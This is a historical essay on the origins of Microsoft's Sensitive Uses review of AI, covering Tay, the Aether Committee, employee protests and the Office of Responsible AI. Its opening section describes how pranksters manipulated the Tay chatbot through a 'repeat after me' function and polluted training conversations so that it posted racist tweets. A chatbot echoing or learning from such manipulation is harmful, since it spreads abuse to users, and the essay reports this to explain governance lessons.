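# How Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review of AI began: Tay, the Aether Committee and the Office of Responsible AI

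## The Tay chatbot and what Microsoft says it learned

Sensitive Uses review is Microsoft's internal process for examining AI projects that could injure people, affect their legal position or life opportunities, or infringe their human rights. Reviewers look at a project before the company deploys it and can advise approval, conditions or refusal. The process grew out of a working group of the Aether Committee, an advisory body of Microsoft staff on AI and ethics, and the Office of Responsible AI has run it since 2019. The *Aether Committee* page of Eric Horvitz's website gives this outline. Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, co-founded and has chaired the committee.

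Several histories of Microsoft's work on AI ethics begin with Tay, a chatbot that the company put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within about a day. Tay certainly embarrassed Microsoft, and the company's executives have talked about it ever since, but it is much less clear that Tay led to the Sensitive Uses review.

### The launch and the withdrawal

Tay's predecessor, a chatbot called XiaoIce, was released by Microsoft in China in 2014 and became very popular, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Microsoft put its users at about 40 million, while Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported 40 million followers on the social network Weibo, of whom 15 million had chatted with it. Vanian also pointed out that XiaoIce drew its language from a heavily censored internet, where local watchdogs would probably have shut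 down anyone who tried to start an offensive conversation, a protection that Twitter lacked.

Microsoft Research and the Bing search division launched Tay on March 23, 2016, to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay was developed by FUSE, an experimental lab led by Lili Cheng, who described the lab's projects to Fastco.Design as social, interactive, high risk and ambiguous. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Microsoft had trained the bot's language on anonymized public data, expected it to improve as more people talked to it, and would record conversations so that it could tailor its replies to each person.

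Within 24 hours, pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started a series of offensive conversations, and Tay was posting racist and sexist tweets. Some of them used a "repeat after me" function, which let users dictate what the bot posted. Four years later, ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* still described it as unclear whether Microsoft had built that function or the bot had learned it. The difference matters because an echo command needs no machine learning, and an engineer can simply remove it. Corrupted training data is harder to fix because the bad material stays in the system after the pranksters have gone. Tay may have had both problems. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that the bot parroted users at first and generated inflammatory conversations later.

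Microsoft took Tay offline. On Thursday a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse the bot's commenting skills. On Friday, March 25, Peter Lee, the corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, apologized in the Microsoft blog post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He said Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility.

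Lee did not explain what the oversight was, as Vanian noticed at the time, so readers cannot tell from the apology what Microsoft needed to fix. A forgotten echo command and a badly protected learning process would need quite different remedies. Lee promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on March 30, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during testing, and it posted some tweets about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

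### The lessons of 2016 and 2017

Lee's own lessons were about how to do research. He thought the challenges were "just as much social as they are technical", because AI systems are shaped by both good and bad interactions. Microsoft would do what it could to limit technical exploits, but it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. Developers therefore had to keep testing their systems with large numbers of people, "often in public forums", and with great caution each time.

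Lee defended careful public release as the way to discover what goes wrong. Sensitive Uses review instead holds a project back so that a committee can consider it before anyone outside the company is exposed to it. A company can do both, but Lee did not propose a committee or a list of risky uses in his post.

Three months later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay on AI in the online magazine Slate. ASU News' *In the news* (2016) gives its title, "The Partnership of the Future", and Boyle (2016), in *Microsoft’s CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*, dates it to June 28 and counts six "musts" for AI and four for humans. Nadella wanted the debate to move away from good machines versus evil ones and toward the values of the people and institutions building them. Coppock, in *Satya Nadella*, reproduced his six requirements for AI:

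- It must assist humanity and respect human autonomy, for instance by taking over dangerous work such as mining.
- It must be transparent, so that people understand how the technology sees and analyzes the world.
- It must maximize efficiency without destroying people's dignity, and a broad range of people should take part in its design.
- It must protect personal and group information in ways that earn trust.
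- It must have "algorithmic accountability", so that humans can undo unintended harm.
- It must guard against bias, so that nobody can use the wrong rules of thumb to discriminate.

The demands on humans concerned empathy, education, creativity, and judgment and accountability. MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft's CEO calls for accountable AI* found the concerns noble but late, because algorithms were already shaping daily life and technology leaders should have been discussing these concerns earlier.

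ITPro's 2020 article presents the essay as Nadella tackling the Tay problem head on. But Tay isn't mentioned in the long extracts that Coppock reproduced or in those in MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence*. Nadella came closest when he called for designing for "the expected and the unexpected" and for AI devices that detect new threats and devise protections. He may have had Tay in mind, but there were plenty of other reasons to write about AI ethics that June. Boyle mentions a month of White House workshops on intelligent machines and a new warning from Stephen Hawking about autonomous weapons.

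Nadella did make the connection himself in September, in an interview with Quartz. He said one of his biggest lessons from Tay was that AI has to withstand attacks. He compared the episode to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic, but said the attackers had instead polluted the "corpus", the text from which the system learns. He called Tay a research prototype, not a product, and admitted that the media no longer made that distinction. He said the experience had helped Microsoft "get more grounded in the design principles" and think harder about accountability and quality assurance. He asked whether a company should launch on a public corpus at all, or try a different one first and watch the results.

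By September 2016 there was a stated link between Tay and Microsoft's principles, but none between Tay and a review of uses, which another answer in the same interview seems to argue against. Quartz had asked about developers who build on Microsoft's image recognition and similar services. Nadella accepted responsibility for bias in the services themselves, "like bugs", but said that Microsoft could not know all the use cases and was "not going to be the 'censors,' or editors". Sensitive Uses reviewers later took on a very similar role. According to Eric Horvitz's website, their advice led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and place limits on others.

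Nadella repeated the point about principles at the London launch of his 2017 book *Hit Refresh*. Shepherd reports in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* that Nadella told the audience the episode had "really influenced our design principles", and that Microsoft had to foresee such attacks and test that its AI would not lose control. He was still talking about how engineers should build a system, not which uses the company should turn down.

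### The six principles of 2018

Microsoft published its current AI principles on January 17, 2018, in the book *The Future Computed* (Microsoft, 2018). Brad Smith, the company's president and chief legal officer, and Harry Shum, who ran its AI and research group, announced the book (Smith and Shum, 2018). The principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In the book, fairness means that an AI system should not affect similarly situated groups differently, and inclusiveness means designing for the full range of human needs, including those of people with disabilities. Transparency and accountability underlie the other four principles. People should understand how a system reached a decision that affects them, and whoever designs and deploys the system must answer for how it operates.

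Of these, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability clearly trace back to Nadella's essay, and inclusiveness traces more loosely to his remarks on dignity and diversity. Reliability and safety is the new principle, and it covers failures like Tay's. Microsoft wrote that systems should work safely even when under attack, and that developers must prevent manipulation such as the introduction of "malicious data". The chapter does not name Tay, but given what Nadella had told Quartz, this principle probably draws at least partly on the lesson of March 2016. The chapter's example of a reliability failure is a medical system that rated asthma patients as less likely to die of pneumonia because it could not account for the faster care they receive.

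*Putting principles into practice*, an undated white paper from Microsoft's later guidance for other organizations, discusses Tay by name under privacy and security. It concludes that people do not always have good intentions and that developers must prepare for attacks on the data from which a system learns. It lists two remedies, "advanced content filters" and supervisors for AI systems that learn automatically. Lee had already reported a lot of filtering before Tay's launch, so the advanced filters were presumably an improvement on filters that had failed. Supervision more specifically addresses what happened on Twitter.

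The same white paper covers sensitive uses in a separate section and does not connect them to Tay. Microsoft's training course *Prepare for responsible AI*, which was still online in June 2026, also treats them separately. It presents Tay as an early lesson in anticipating misuse and designing safeguards "from day one". Its examples of sensitive uses are facial recognition and automated decisions in policing, hiring and credit.

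### Crampton's account and the facial recognition errors

The strongest statement about Tay's influence on governance came in 2020 from Natasha Crampton, the head of the Office of Responsible AI. CCS Insight's *Microsoft Seeks Responsible AI*, which covered a Microsoft event in Brussels, reports that she called two experiences "instrumental" in shaping governance policies: Tay and the 2018 failure of Microsoft's facial recognition technology on certain skin tones.

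CCS Insight, an analyst firm, did not name a study, but the description fits Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. They tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which is a different task from recognizing who the person is. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist supplied the definitive skin type labels. They then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017, and found these error rates:

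| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3%, the lowest of the three, but that average hid the gap between groups. *Gender Shades* also checked whether poorer photographs from some parliaments could explain the gap by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied widely. There, Microsoft's system made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

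These results fit a review concerned with people's rights and opportunities much better than Tay does. But Horvitz's website dates the working group's proposal of criteria for sensitive uses to 2017, and *Gender Shades* came out in February 2018. The published finding therefore came too late to prompt the proposal, though word of it may have reached the group early, since Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research. It could still have shaped the policies that Crampton's office wrote afterwards, which would be enough to make it "instrumental". The outcomes that CCS Insight listed were guidelines for bots and notices about the limits of facial recognition, not the review.

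### Did Tay lead to the review?

Two outside accounts go further than Crampton did. In April 2020, ITPro called Tay a wake-up call for a company that had few internal processes for governing AI. It described Nadella's essay as "now regarded as the genesis" of the company's current policies, without saying who holds that view. It also described Crampton's policies, including the assessment of sensitive uses, as safeguards against a repeat of Tay. This is the most direct claim of a link between Tay and the policies, but it comes from the journalist, and none of Crampton's remarks quoted in the article mentions the chatbot.

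The other account is the World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech*, from February 2021, which summarizes a case study written with Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. In this account, the response to Tay led to the 2018 principles, which Microsoft then put into practice through a governance structure that included the sensitive use function. But by Horvitz's dates, the working group was proposing its criteria before the principles were published, and his account of how the review began does not mention Tay. In a later interview with Microsoft's UK news site, Crampton also said the company's work on these issues began in 2017 with the Aether Committee.

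Neither Lee nor Nadella is on record in 2016 or 2017 as connecting Tay with a review of uses. Claims that Tay shaped Microsoft's governance date from 2020 and after, when the company had a new office to explain and could use a well-known failure to do it. The claims may still be true. Internal papers from Aether's first year might show that its members had Tay in mind, and an embarrassment on that scale could easily have made executives more willing to fund an ethics committee. But that kind of general influence is hard to confirm or rule out, and it would not explain why the review process was built around injury, legal status and human rights. Reviewers might have stopped Tay because of the risk of psychological harm, but only if they had foreseen how Twitter users would treat it, which Lee's team had failed to do despite extensive testing.

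## The Aether Committee and its first working groups

Sensitive Uses review took shape inside the Aether Committee, whatever Tay contributed to it. The committee was advisory, and people inside and outside Microsoft were soon arguing about how much its advice was worth.

### Founders and dates

Microsoft announced Aether on July 12, 2017, at an event in London. Bloomberg's report, which TechCentral carried, described a company-wide panel with representatives from each division, chaired by Horvitz and reporting directly to Nadella. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new lab to explore multi-purpose AI, adds ethics panel* (2017) repeated this the same day. CCS Insight's *Microsoft Showcases Its AI Leadership* said that Aether would "act in an advisory capacity" and produce a design guide for product teams, based on the ten principles in Nadella's 2016 essay.

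The bigger news that day was a research lab, and Harry Shum left the committee out of the post that Microsoft (2017) published about the event. A week later Horvitz (2017), in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, wrote that Microsoft had "recently announced the formation" of the panel. All of this sounds like a brand-new body, but later accounts disagree about when it began:

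- **2016.** According to Eric Horvitz's website, he and Brad Smith co-founded the committee that year, though the same page calls 2017 its first year. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, from 2020, also gives 2016.
- **2017.** A later Microsoft page gives this as the year of the launch. So does MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*, which also names Horvitz and Smith as the founders. Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics*, from April 2019, probably belongs here too. It places the launch in the summer after a conference speech by Nadella, and the speech after his 2016 essay.
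- **2018.** Biometric Update's *Tech giants and civil society seek to institutionalize AI ethics*, also from April 2019, has Microsoft forming the group "last year".

The last date is wrong, since journalists had written about Aether in July 2017. The other two can both be right. Horvitz and Smith may have agreed on the committee in 2016 and started its regular work in 2017, which would explain why Horvitz gives 2016 as the founding year and 2017 as the first year. This is an inference from the dates, and it doesn't fit perfectly with Bloomberg's report that Microsoft was still "creating" the panel in July 2017. If the committee was conceived in 2016, that was at most nine months after Microsoft withdrew Tay.

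Accounts of who founded Aether also differ. On March 29, 2018, Nadella told the whole company in *Satya Nadella email to employees* (2018) that Shum and Smith had established it, without mentioning Horvitz. When Horvitz quoted that sentence on a slide in *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance* (2022), he replaced the two names with "[we]". The simplest explanation is that Nadella named the responsible executives and left out the scientist who did the work. Axios describes Smith and Shum as leading the group "at the executive level", and Shum's division included the research labs that Horvitz directed.

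### Members and working groups

Nadella's email was mostly about a reorganization of Microsoft's engineering teams, and Aether came up near the end. He gave the committee two jobs, formulating internal policies in advance and working out "how to respond to specific issues in a responsible way". The second job grew into Sensitive Uses review. Horvitz had already written in 2017 that the panel should spot "potential abuses of AI before they start".

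Nadella described the committee's members as senior leaders from across the company. By April 2019 the group had more than 100 employees, according to Axios. That figure presumably includes the working groups, since 100 people would be too many to deliberate on a case together. Natasha Crampton was the committee's chief counsel before she led the Office of Responsible AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Microsoft also created a full-time post in AI policy and ethics in 2018 and gave it to Tim O'Brien, a general manager who had worked at the company for 15 years.

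In 2017 and 2018 Aether stood for "AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research". By 2020 Microsoft had expanded it to "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research", which refers more explicitly to the consequences of AI. Horvitz's website still uses the older version.

Much of the work went on in the working groups, each with experts in its field as co-chairs. Horvitz presented an initial set in 2018. In its 2020 document Microsoft listed six, covering these subjects:

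- sensitive uses of AI
- bias and fairness
- intelligibility and explanation, meaning whether people can understand why a system recommends something
- reliability and safety
- human-AI interaction
- engineering best practices

VentureBeat counted seven groups the same year, in a report on a case study by Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. Craig Shank, a vice president in Microsoft's legal and policy department (Corporate, External and Legal Affairs), co-chaired the reliability and safety group, according to his profile on the OECD's AI website. Horvitz's website does not name the chairs of the Sensitive Uses group.

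The groups' products for engineers included guidelines for human-AI interaction and software such as Fairlearn, which helps developers build classifiers that meet a chosen fairness constraint. Engineers could choose whether to use these tools. The Sensitive Uses group had a more confrontational job because it reviewed particular projects and could advise Microsoft to give up revenue.

### The route of a hard case

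Eric Horvitz's website describes how Aether handled difficult cases when it still ran the review. The Sensitive Uses working group considered cases first. It presented challenging or novel ones to the full Aether Committee, whose members discussed them and refined the group's conclusions. If questions remained or new considerations had come up, the committee took the case to the Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives. The executives received a summary of the case and the results of both earlier discussions, often with several options and an assessment of the tradeoffs of each.

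When the committee sends several options, executives can see what they would give up by choosing one over another, and the experts don't have to settle their disagreements with a compromise. But this leaves the choice to people who are responsible for sales. It also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they followed the committee's advice, since executives who approve have not overruled a committee that listed both "approve with limits" and "decline".

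Horvitz writes that the committee asked the leadership for "input", which leaves unclear who made the final decision. He also describes the review as "potential gating", so reviewers could perhaps hold a project back while they considered it. He gives no figures for how many cases reached the leadership and describes none in which the leadership and the committee disagreed.

### "This committee has teeth"

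In a lecture at a Carnegie Mellon University conference on ethics and AI on April 9, 2018, Horvitz said of Aether that "this committee has teeth", GeekWire reported. The committee reviewed how customers could use Microsoft's AI, and its recommendations went up to senior leadership. "Significant sales have been cut off," he said. In other sales, Microsoft had set written limits on use, for example that a customer "may not use data-driven pattern recognition for use in face recognition".

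Horvitz named no customers and did not say which applications Microsoft had ruled out, though he referred to the company's human rights commitments. He could have meant many different customers and uses, since over the previous year or so Microsoft had been providing government and industry customers with cloud services that included face and emotion recognition.

Journalists then had trouble describing what Microsoft had cut off. GeekWire's story originally opened by saying that Microsoft had "cut off some of its customers", and a blog's repost of Boyle (2018), in *Microsoft is cutting off some sales over AI ethics*, preserves that wording. The opening now refers to cutting off "significant sales". The headline was also softened to "turning down some sales", as quoted in a footnote in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018* (2018). CIO Dive added a note at the top of its report saying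 that it had updated the article to reflect Horvitz's comments. The updated version still describes Microsoft as "systematically" terminating sales to "potential customers", although potential customers have not yet bought anything.

The wording matters because cutting off a customer means withdrawing a product already in use, and probably a contract dispute. Turning down a sale is easier, and is what a review before deployment would normally lead to. Horvitz's words could describe either, but later versions of the story suggest that Microsoft turned down sales.

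Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the lost sales. In a statement to both outlets, it said it had created Aether to "identify, study and recommend policies, procedures, and best practices", and it gave GeekWire no further details. The only public evidence in 2018 that the committee had real power was therefore the word of its own chair. "Significant" could mean one large contract or a dozen small ones. Biometric Update repeated the claim a year later, qualifying it with "reportedly".

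Still, the lecture helps date the review. Horvitz listed the misuses that worried him: raising the risk of death or serious injury, denying people resources and services, facilitating human rights violations, and manipulating voters. The first three closely match the three criteria for a sensitive use. This supports his later statement that the working group had proposed the criteria in 2017, or at least shows that the ideas existed by the following spring. In the Pittsburgh lecture he also called Tay "a great example of things going awry", but GeekWire reports the remark in a passage about AI systems that monitor their own performance, not about the committee.

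### Protests over government contracts

Employees could judge the committee by Microsoft's work for the US government. In their first open letter, in June 2018, they demanded that the company cancel its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. They also asked for a review of government contracts but did not name Aether. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* includes the full letter.

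Employees did bring up the committee in October, when an anonymous group published a letter urging Microsoft not to bid for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Defense Department. Microsoft said it could not verify the letter, but Medium, which hosted it, confirmed that Microsoft employees had written it, according to The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. The group complained of "an opaque ethics body that arbitrates moral decisions" and said that ordinary employees could not know whether their code would help to harm or surveil people.

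The same employees wanted this opaque committee to review JEDI. CRN's *Employees To Microsoft* reports that they argued Microsoft's own book of principles, *The Future Computed*, required it. According to Packt Hub, they wanted Aether to review the cloud and edge services involved, and asked what the AI principles meant for "the violent application of powerful A.I. technology". Principles such as fairness, reliability and privacy describe how a system should work, but a weapon can be reliable and secure, so someone still has to decide whether Microsoft should build it.

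Smith defended the company's military work in a post Microsoft published later that month. He wrote that Microsoft had "readily decided this summer" to pursue JEDI because of its longstanding support for the Defense Department, and that employees who objected could look for other work within the company. Smith was a co-founder and executive sponsor of Aether, but he did not mention the committee, although the post would have been an obvious place to do so if it had advised on the bid.

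The next letter, in February 2019, was harsher. Microsoft had won a $479 million Army contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers in training and combat, with the stated aim of "increased lethality". Employees demanded that it cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an independent, external ethics board with the power to enforce a public policy on acceptable use. They called Aether "opaque to Microsoft workers, and clearly not robust enough to prevent weapons development" in the letter, which Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) printed in full. The organizers claimed more than 50 signatures at first and over 250 a few days later, from a workforce of around 130,000.

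Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Demand Company End $480 Million Contract With US Army* added that the board consisted of top executives rather than independent ombudsmen, and that most employees apparently did not know its tenets. Gizmodo also wrote that Microsoft had no document comparable to Google's AI principles. This was wrong, because Microsoft had published its six principles a year earlier, but unlike Google's, they did not list applications the company would not pursue, such as weapons. When Gizmodo asked how the board operated, Microsoft declined to comment and referred it to the company's October post, which did not mention Aether.

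The Army contract is weaker evidence of Aether's failure than the employees thought. It would show that the committee lacked power if its members had advised against the deal and been overruled. But they may equally have approved it, asked for limits, or never seen it, and none of the reports on the letter establishes which. Nobody had given Aether the job of keeping Microsoft out of weapons work. The employees' complaint about secrecy is much stronger, because neither they nor anyone outside Microsoft could find out what the committee had done.

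### Outside criticism and Aether's influence

Researchers at the AI Now Institute, then a group at New York University, made a broader version of this complaint in December 2018. They mainly criticized Google and mentioned Microsoft only in a list of companies that had assembled ethics boards, advisors or teams, but their argument applies to Aether quite well. They wrote that outsiders can compare a company's decision with its principles after the fact, but cannot see how the company reached the decision or reverse it. They called this a "trust us" form of self-governance and warned that it could forestall binding regulation. A 2019 Bloomberg article, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around*, likewise listed Microsoft among the companies whose boards, experts suspected, served to head off new rules.

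One finding in the *AI Now Report 2018* supports having a body like the Sensitive Uses group. The report cites an experiment in which telling engineers to consider a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions. If written principles do so little by themselves, a company needs somebody to apply them to cases. In Pittsburgh, Horvitz said he could imagine a role for an outside body like the Food and Drug Administration, and he did not claim that internal review was enough.

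Aether also drew praise. In April 2019 Google disbanded an outside advisory board within about a week of appointing it, after protests over its membership, and Axios judged that Microsoft's more systematic approach had caused much less animosity. Axios praised Microsoft's "political savvy" but had no evidence on whether Aether's reviews changed what the company sold.

Better evidence of Aether's influence came in 2020, when VentureBeat reported Newman's finding that the committee had helped write Microsoft's internal policy on Defense Department contracts. She also described its role in deciding policy on facial recognition in a federal prison. Newman had interviewed Horvitz and other leaders, so this is still partly the company's account, but it suggests that the committee had more say over military work than Smith revealed in his post. VentureBeat doesn't say what the defense policy contained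 or when Microsoft adopted it. If Microsoft adopted it before the JEDI bid, Aether had helped set the terms for the work that employees were protesting against, but if it came later, it looks more like a response to the protests.

Ethics review was not yet a routine step for Microsoft's products. In spring 2019, Shum told a conference that the company would add an "A.I. ethics review" to its pre-release privacy, security and accessibility audits, according to Dice's *Microsoft Hints at Ethics Review for A.I. Development* (2019). Until then, a project presumably reached Aether only if somebody recognized it as sensitive and sent it there.

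## The Office of Responsible AI takes over the review

A few months after Shum promised a routine ethics review, Microsoft handed the Sensitive Uses process to a new Office of Responsible AI (ORA). Unlike Aether, which stayed on as an adviser, the office could set rules for the whole company.

### Why a committee was not enough

Aether's members could deliberate on a case once someone brought it to them, but they could not tell engineers what to do beforehand. ITPro wrote in 2020 that the committee promoted "fairly vague principles" and could not create or enforce policy, and that its limits soon became clear. The article gives no example of a team ignoring the committee's advice, so this may be the journalist's reading of its remit rather than a report of an actual failure. In the same article, Crampton more diplomatically called her office "the governance complement to the advisory function"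 of Aether, meaning that the committee would work through difficult questions and ORA would define the company-wide approach and everyone's roles.

Microsoft presents the change as an expansion. In *Putting principles into practice*, a white paper that also discusses Tay, it wrote that Aether first reviewed sensitive cases as they arose. Microsoft then added company-wide rules, training materials, a network of advisers inside teams, and tools that connect to sales and engineering workflows. The additions make sense because a lesson from one case helps the next team only if someone turns it into a rule.

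By Horvitz's dates, the working group proposed its criteria in 2017, before Microsoft issued the first version of its company-wide rules in autumn 2019. Microsoft reversed that order in a January 2021 post, *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*. The company argued that no exhaustive set of rules could cover every social and technical question, and that "this led us to create a process" for reviewing high-impact cases. That is a decent argument for having both rules and a review process.

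Because the reviews came first, the people writing the rules had real cases to learn from. For example, according to the same post, reviewers had learned that Microsoft needed to communicate better with customers about using AI responsibly, so the company developed Transparency Notes. These explain a system's purpose, capabilities and limits in terms that fall between marketing and technical documentation. Microsoft wrote the first one for Face API, its facial recognition service.

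### The office's start and early staff

Sources give different dates for ORA's creation. ITPro gives 2018, Eric Horvitz's website gives 2019, and CCS Insight reported that Microsoft unveiled the office in January 2020. ITPro also reports that Crampton had headed it since July 2019.

The office most likely started work in July 2019. Microsoft later counted its sensitive use reviews from that month, which is also the start of its fiscal year and a natural time to fund a new office. The January 2020 date is consistent with this if Microsoft waited six months to announce the office. ITPro's date of 2018 is harder to explain. Executives may have decided to create the office that year, but the article names nobody who ran it before Crampton, and Horvitz, whose committee helped form it, dates it to 2019.

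Crampton already knew the committee's work from serving as its lead counsel. According to a speaker biography from ChIPs, a network for women in technology, law and policy, she studied law and information systems in Auckland and worked on copyright, privacy and internet safety at law firms in Australia and New Zealand. She then spent seven years at Microsoft's subsidiaries in the two countries, helping heavily regulated customers move to the cloud. The biography describes her as Microsoft's first Chief Responsible AI Officer "since 2019", but in 2020 both ITPro and CCS Insight described her as the head of the office, so she may have received the title after she started the job.

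Daniel Kluttz, a sociologist by training and a former lawyer, now leads the team that runs the reviews. He said on Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that he came to the company from Berkeley in 2019. Kluttz said that the Sensitive Uses program had been at Microsoft "since 2019", but also that Microsoft Research had "incubated" it with Aether before that. He was evidently counting from the program's move to the Office of Responsible AI, since Microsoft credits the process with a refusal as early as 2018.

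### Four functions, and what Aether kept

Microsoft gave ORA four functions, which CCS Insight and the white paper describe in much the same way:

- internal policy, meaning company-wide rules and a definition of who is responsible for what
- enablement, or getting employees, customers and partners ready to adopt responsible AI practices
- case management, which is the review of sensitive uses
- public policy, or helping to shape laws, norms and standards outside the company

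Case management came most directly from Aether. Horvitz writes that several of the committee's functions moved to ORA, but names only the Sensitive Uses review. At first the move was only partial. In the process described in the white paper, which Microsoft wrote while it was still piloting its new rules, ORA helps to gather the facts and look for precedents, but Aether's working group still deliberates on cases that have none. Horvitz now describes the program as "overseen and operated" by ORA, but does not say when the deliberation moved.

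ORA's role in internal policy was partly new. Aether had helped draft policies but could only recommend them, while ORA could issue rules. ORA wrote the main set, the Responsible AI Standard, with help from Aether's experts.

Enablement was probably important to the review because reviewers relied on employees to recognize and report sensitive projects. In 2020, more than 145,000 employees took a mandatory course that covered the process. ORA also helped develop Envision AI, a workshop in which participants work through real situations from a Microsoft project on personal AI agents and then assess the impact of their own systems.

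Aether kept responsibility for open research questions. In one 2019 project, it looked for ways to certify where a photograph or video came from. This led to a collaboration with the BBC, CBC and The New York Times and later to an industry standard. The committee also organizes "Laser studies", in which experts from across Microsoft spend weeks or months on a new technology. These groups studied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4 months before their general release. An advisory body is well suited to this work because its members can explore a problem without having to settle a customer's request.

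### The hub and the spokes

Microsoft calls this a hub-and-spoke model and had already used it for privacy, security and accessibility. A central group sets the rules and provides expertise, and people inside each engineering or sales team apply the rules. A central office could hardly follow every project at a company this large, and teams left to themselves would each interpret the principles differently.

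In the January 2021 post, the hub consists of Aether, ORA and Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE). The RAISE group builds systems and tools so that engineers can follow the rules as part of their ordinary work. Microsoft wrote that it had learned the value of such tools from its experience with GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

The spokes include the Responsible AI Champs, employees in engineering and sales teams who take on the role on top of their full-time jobs. A Champ explains the principles to colleagues, helps them follow the rules, warns managers about unintended harms, and passes on questions and sensitive uses. Microsoft made the role advisory and deliberately avoided "a policing function", which probably makes colleagues more willing to talk. But a team's leaders nominate its Champ, and a Champ who reports a lucrative project has to keep working for those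 leaders and with the people who want to sell it.

Above the hub, the Senior Leadership Team sets the company's AI principles and human rights commitments. It also makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant cases.

ORA belonged to Corporate, External and Legal Affairs (CELA), the legal and policy department under Brad Smith. It seems to have started in CELA's Technology and Corporate Responsibility group, alongside the environmental sustainability team. In a memo to the department on June 29, 2021, Smith (2021) announced that responsible AI would move to Privacy and Regulatory Affairs, under the company's chief privacy officer, Julie Brill. He expected "rapidly expanding global technology regulation" and wanted most of CELA's regulatory work in two growing teams. Responsible AI therefore joined privacy, digital safety and accessibility compliance, as Microsoft had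 begun to treat it more as a future legal obligation than as a social commitment.

### The first Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft published the first version of the Responsible AI Standard internally in autumn 2019. It set out steps for teams developing or deploying AI, and a key part of these steps was organized by stage of development. Microsoft researchers had found that AI projects go through consistent stages but developers do not share a common set of tools.

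The company piloted the rules in phases with 10 engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. The teams appreciated the examples of how problems can arise. They sometimes struggled with how open-ended the Standard's considerations were, and asked for more concrete requirements and criteria. They also wanted more tools and templates, and a closer fit with the way they already developed software.

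The teams found ORA's first attempt at rules too vague to follow, the same flaw that had made Aether's principles unenforceable. An engineer who only has to "consider" fairness can do so without changing anything, whereas somebody else can check whether a system meets a concrete requirement. For the second version, previewed to employees in January 2021, Microsoft planned mandatory requirements tied to specific goals under each principle, with methods for meeting each one.

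The rollout also seems to have taken longer than Crampton expected. She told ITPro in spring 2020 that the pilot had been running for nearly five months and that more groups would join soon. She expected the Standard to be in place across the company by the end of the next financial year, in 2021. In January 2021 Microsoft was still collecting feedback and preparing to replace the first version, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) dates the update to 2022. The first version may never have applied to the whole company.

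That made the Sensitive Uses review more important in ORA's early years. Microsoft expected all employees to report sensitive uses, even if their teams were not in the pilot. The reviewers could also attach conditions to a particular project before the general rules were settled.

### Independence and the final decision

ORA fixed several of Aether's weaknesses. It had the authority to issue rules, and it gave employees a regular channel for reporting cases and trained them to use it. The review was still not independent, because everyone who handled a case, from the Champ to the Senior Leadership Team, worked for Microsoft, which wanted to sell the product.

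ORA was an internal office, not the external board that the HoloLens protesters had demanded. It had more authority than Aether but was no more independent of management. Smith had co-founded Aether, ran the department that housed ORA and, as president, was one of the company's top executives. The reviewers had a powerful ally if he supported them, but would have needed to persuade his fellow executives if he disagreed.

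Insiders can see confidential details of a deal and raise concerns early, when a team can still change its design, whereas an outside board might hear of a project only after Microsoft had signed the contract. In the white paper, Microsoft recommended that a governance system report to top decision-makers and have enough money, staff and authority to change what the company does. ORA could plausibly meet that test, but the test doesn't cover cases where those decision-makers want the deal.

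The executives also had a financial stake in the outcome. According to Microsoft's *2019 Proxy Statement* (2019), at least 70% of the target pay of its named executives, a small group at the top, was in equity. Refusing a large contract could cost them money, but a scandal could too. CCS Insight argued that Microsoft's approach was increasing trust in its cloud business, which would give the company a commercial reason to turn down bad projects, especially when customers hear about the refusal.

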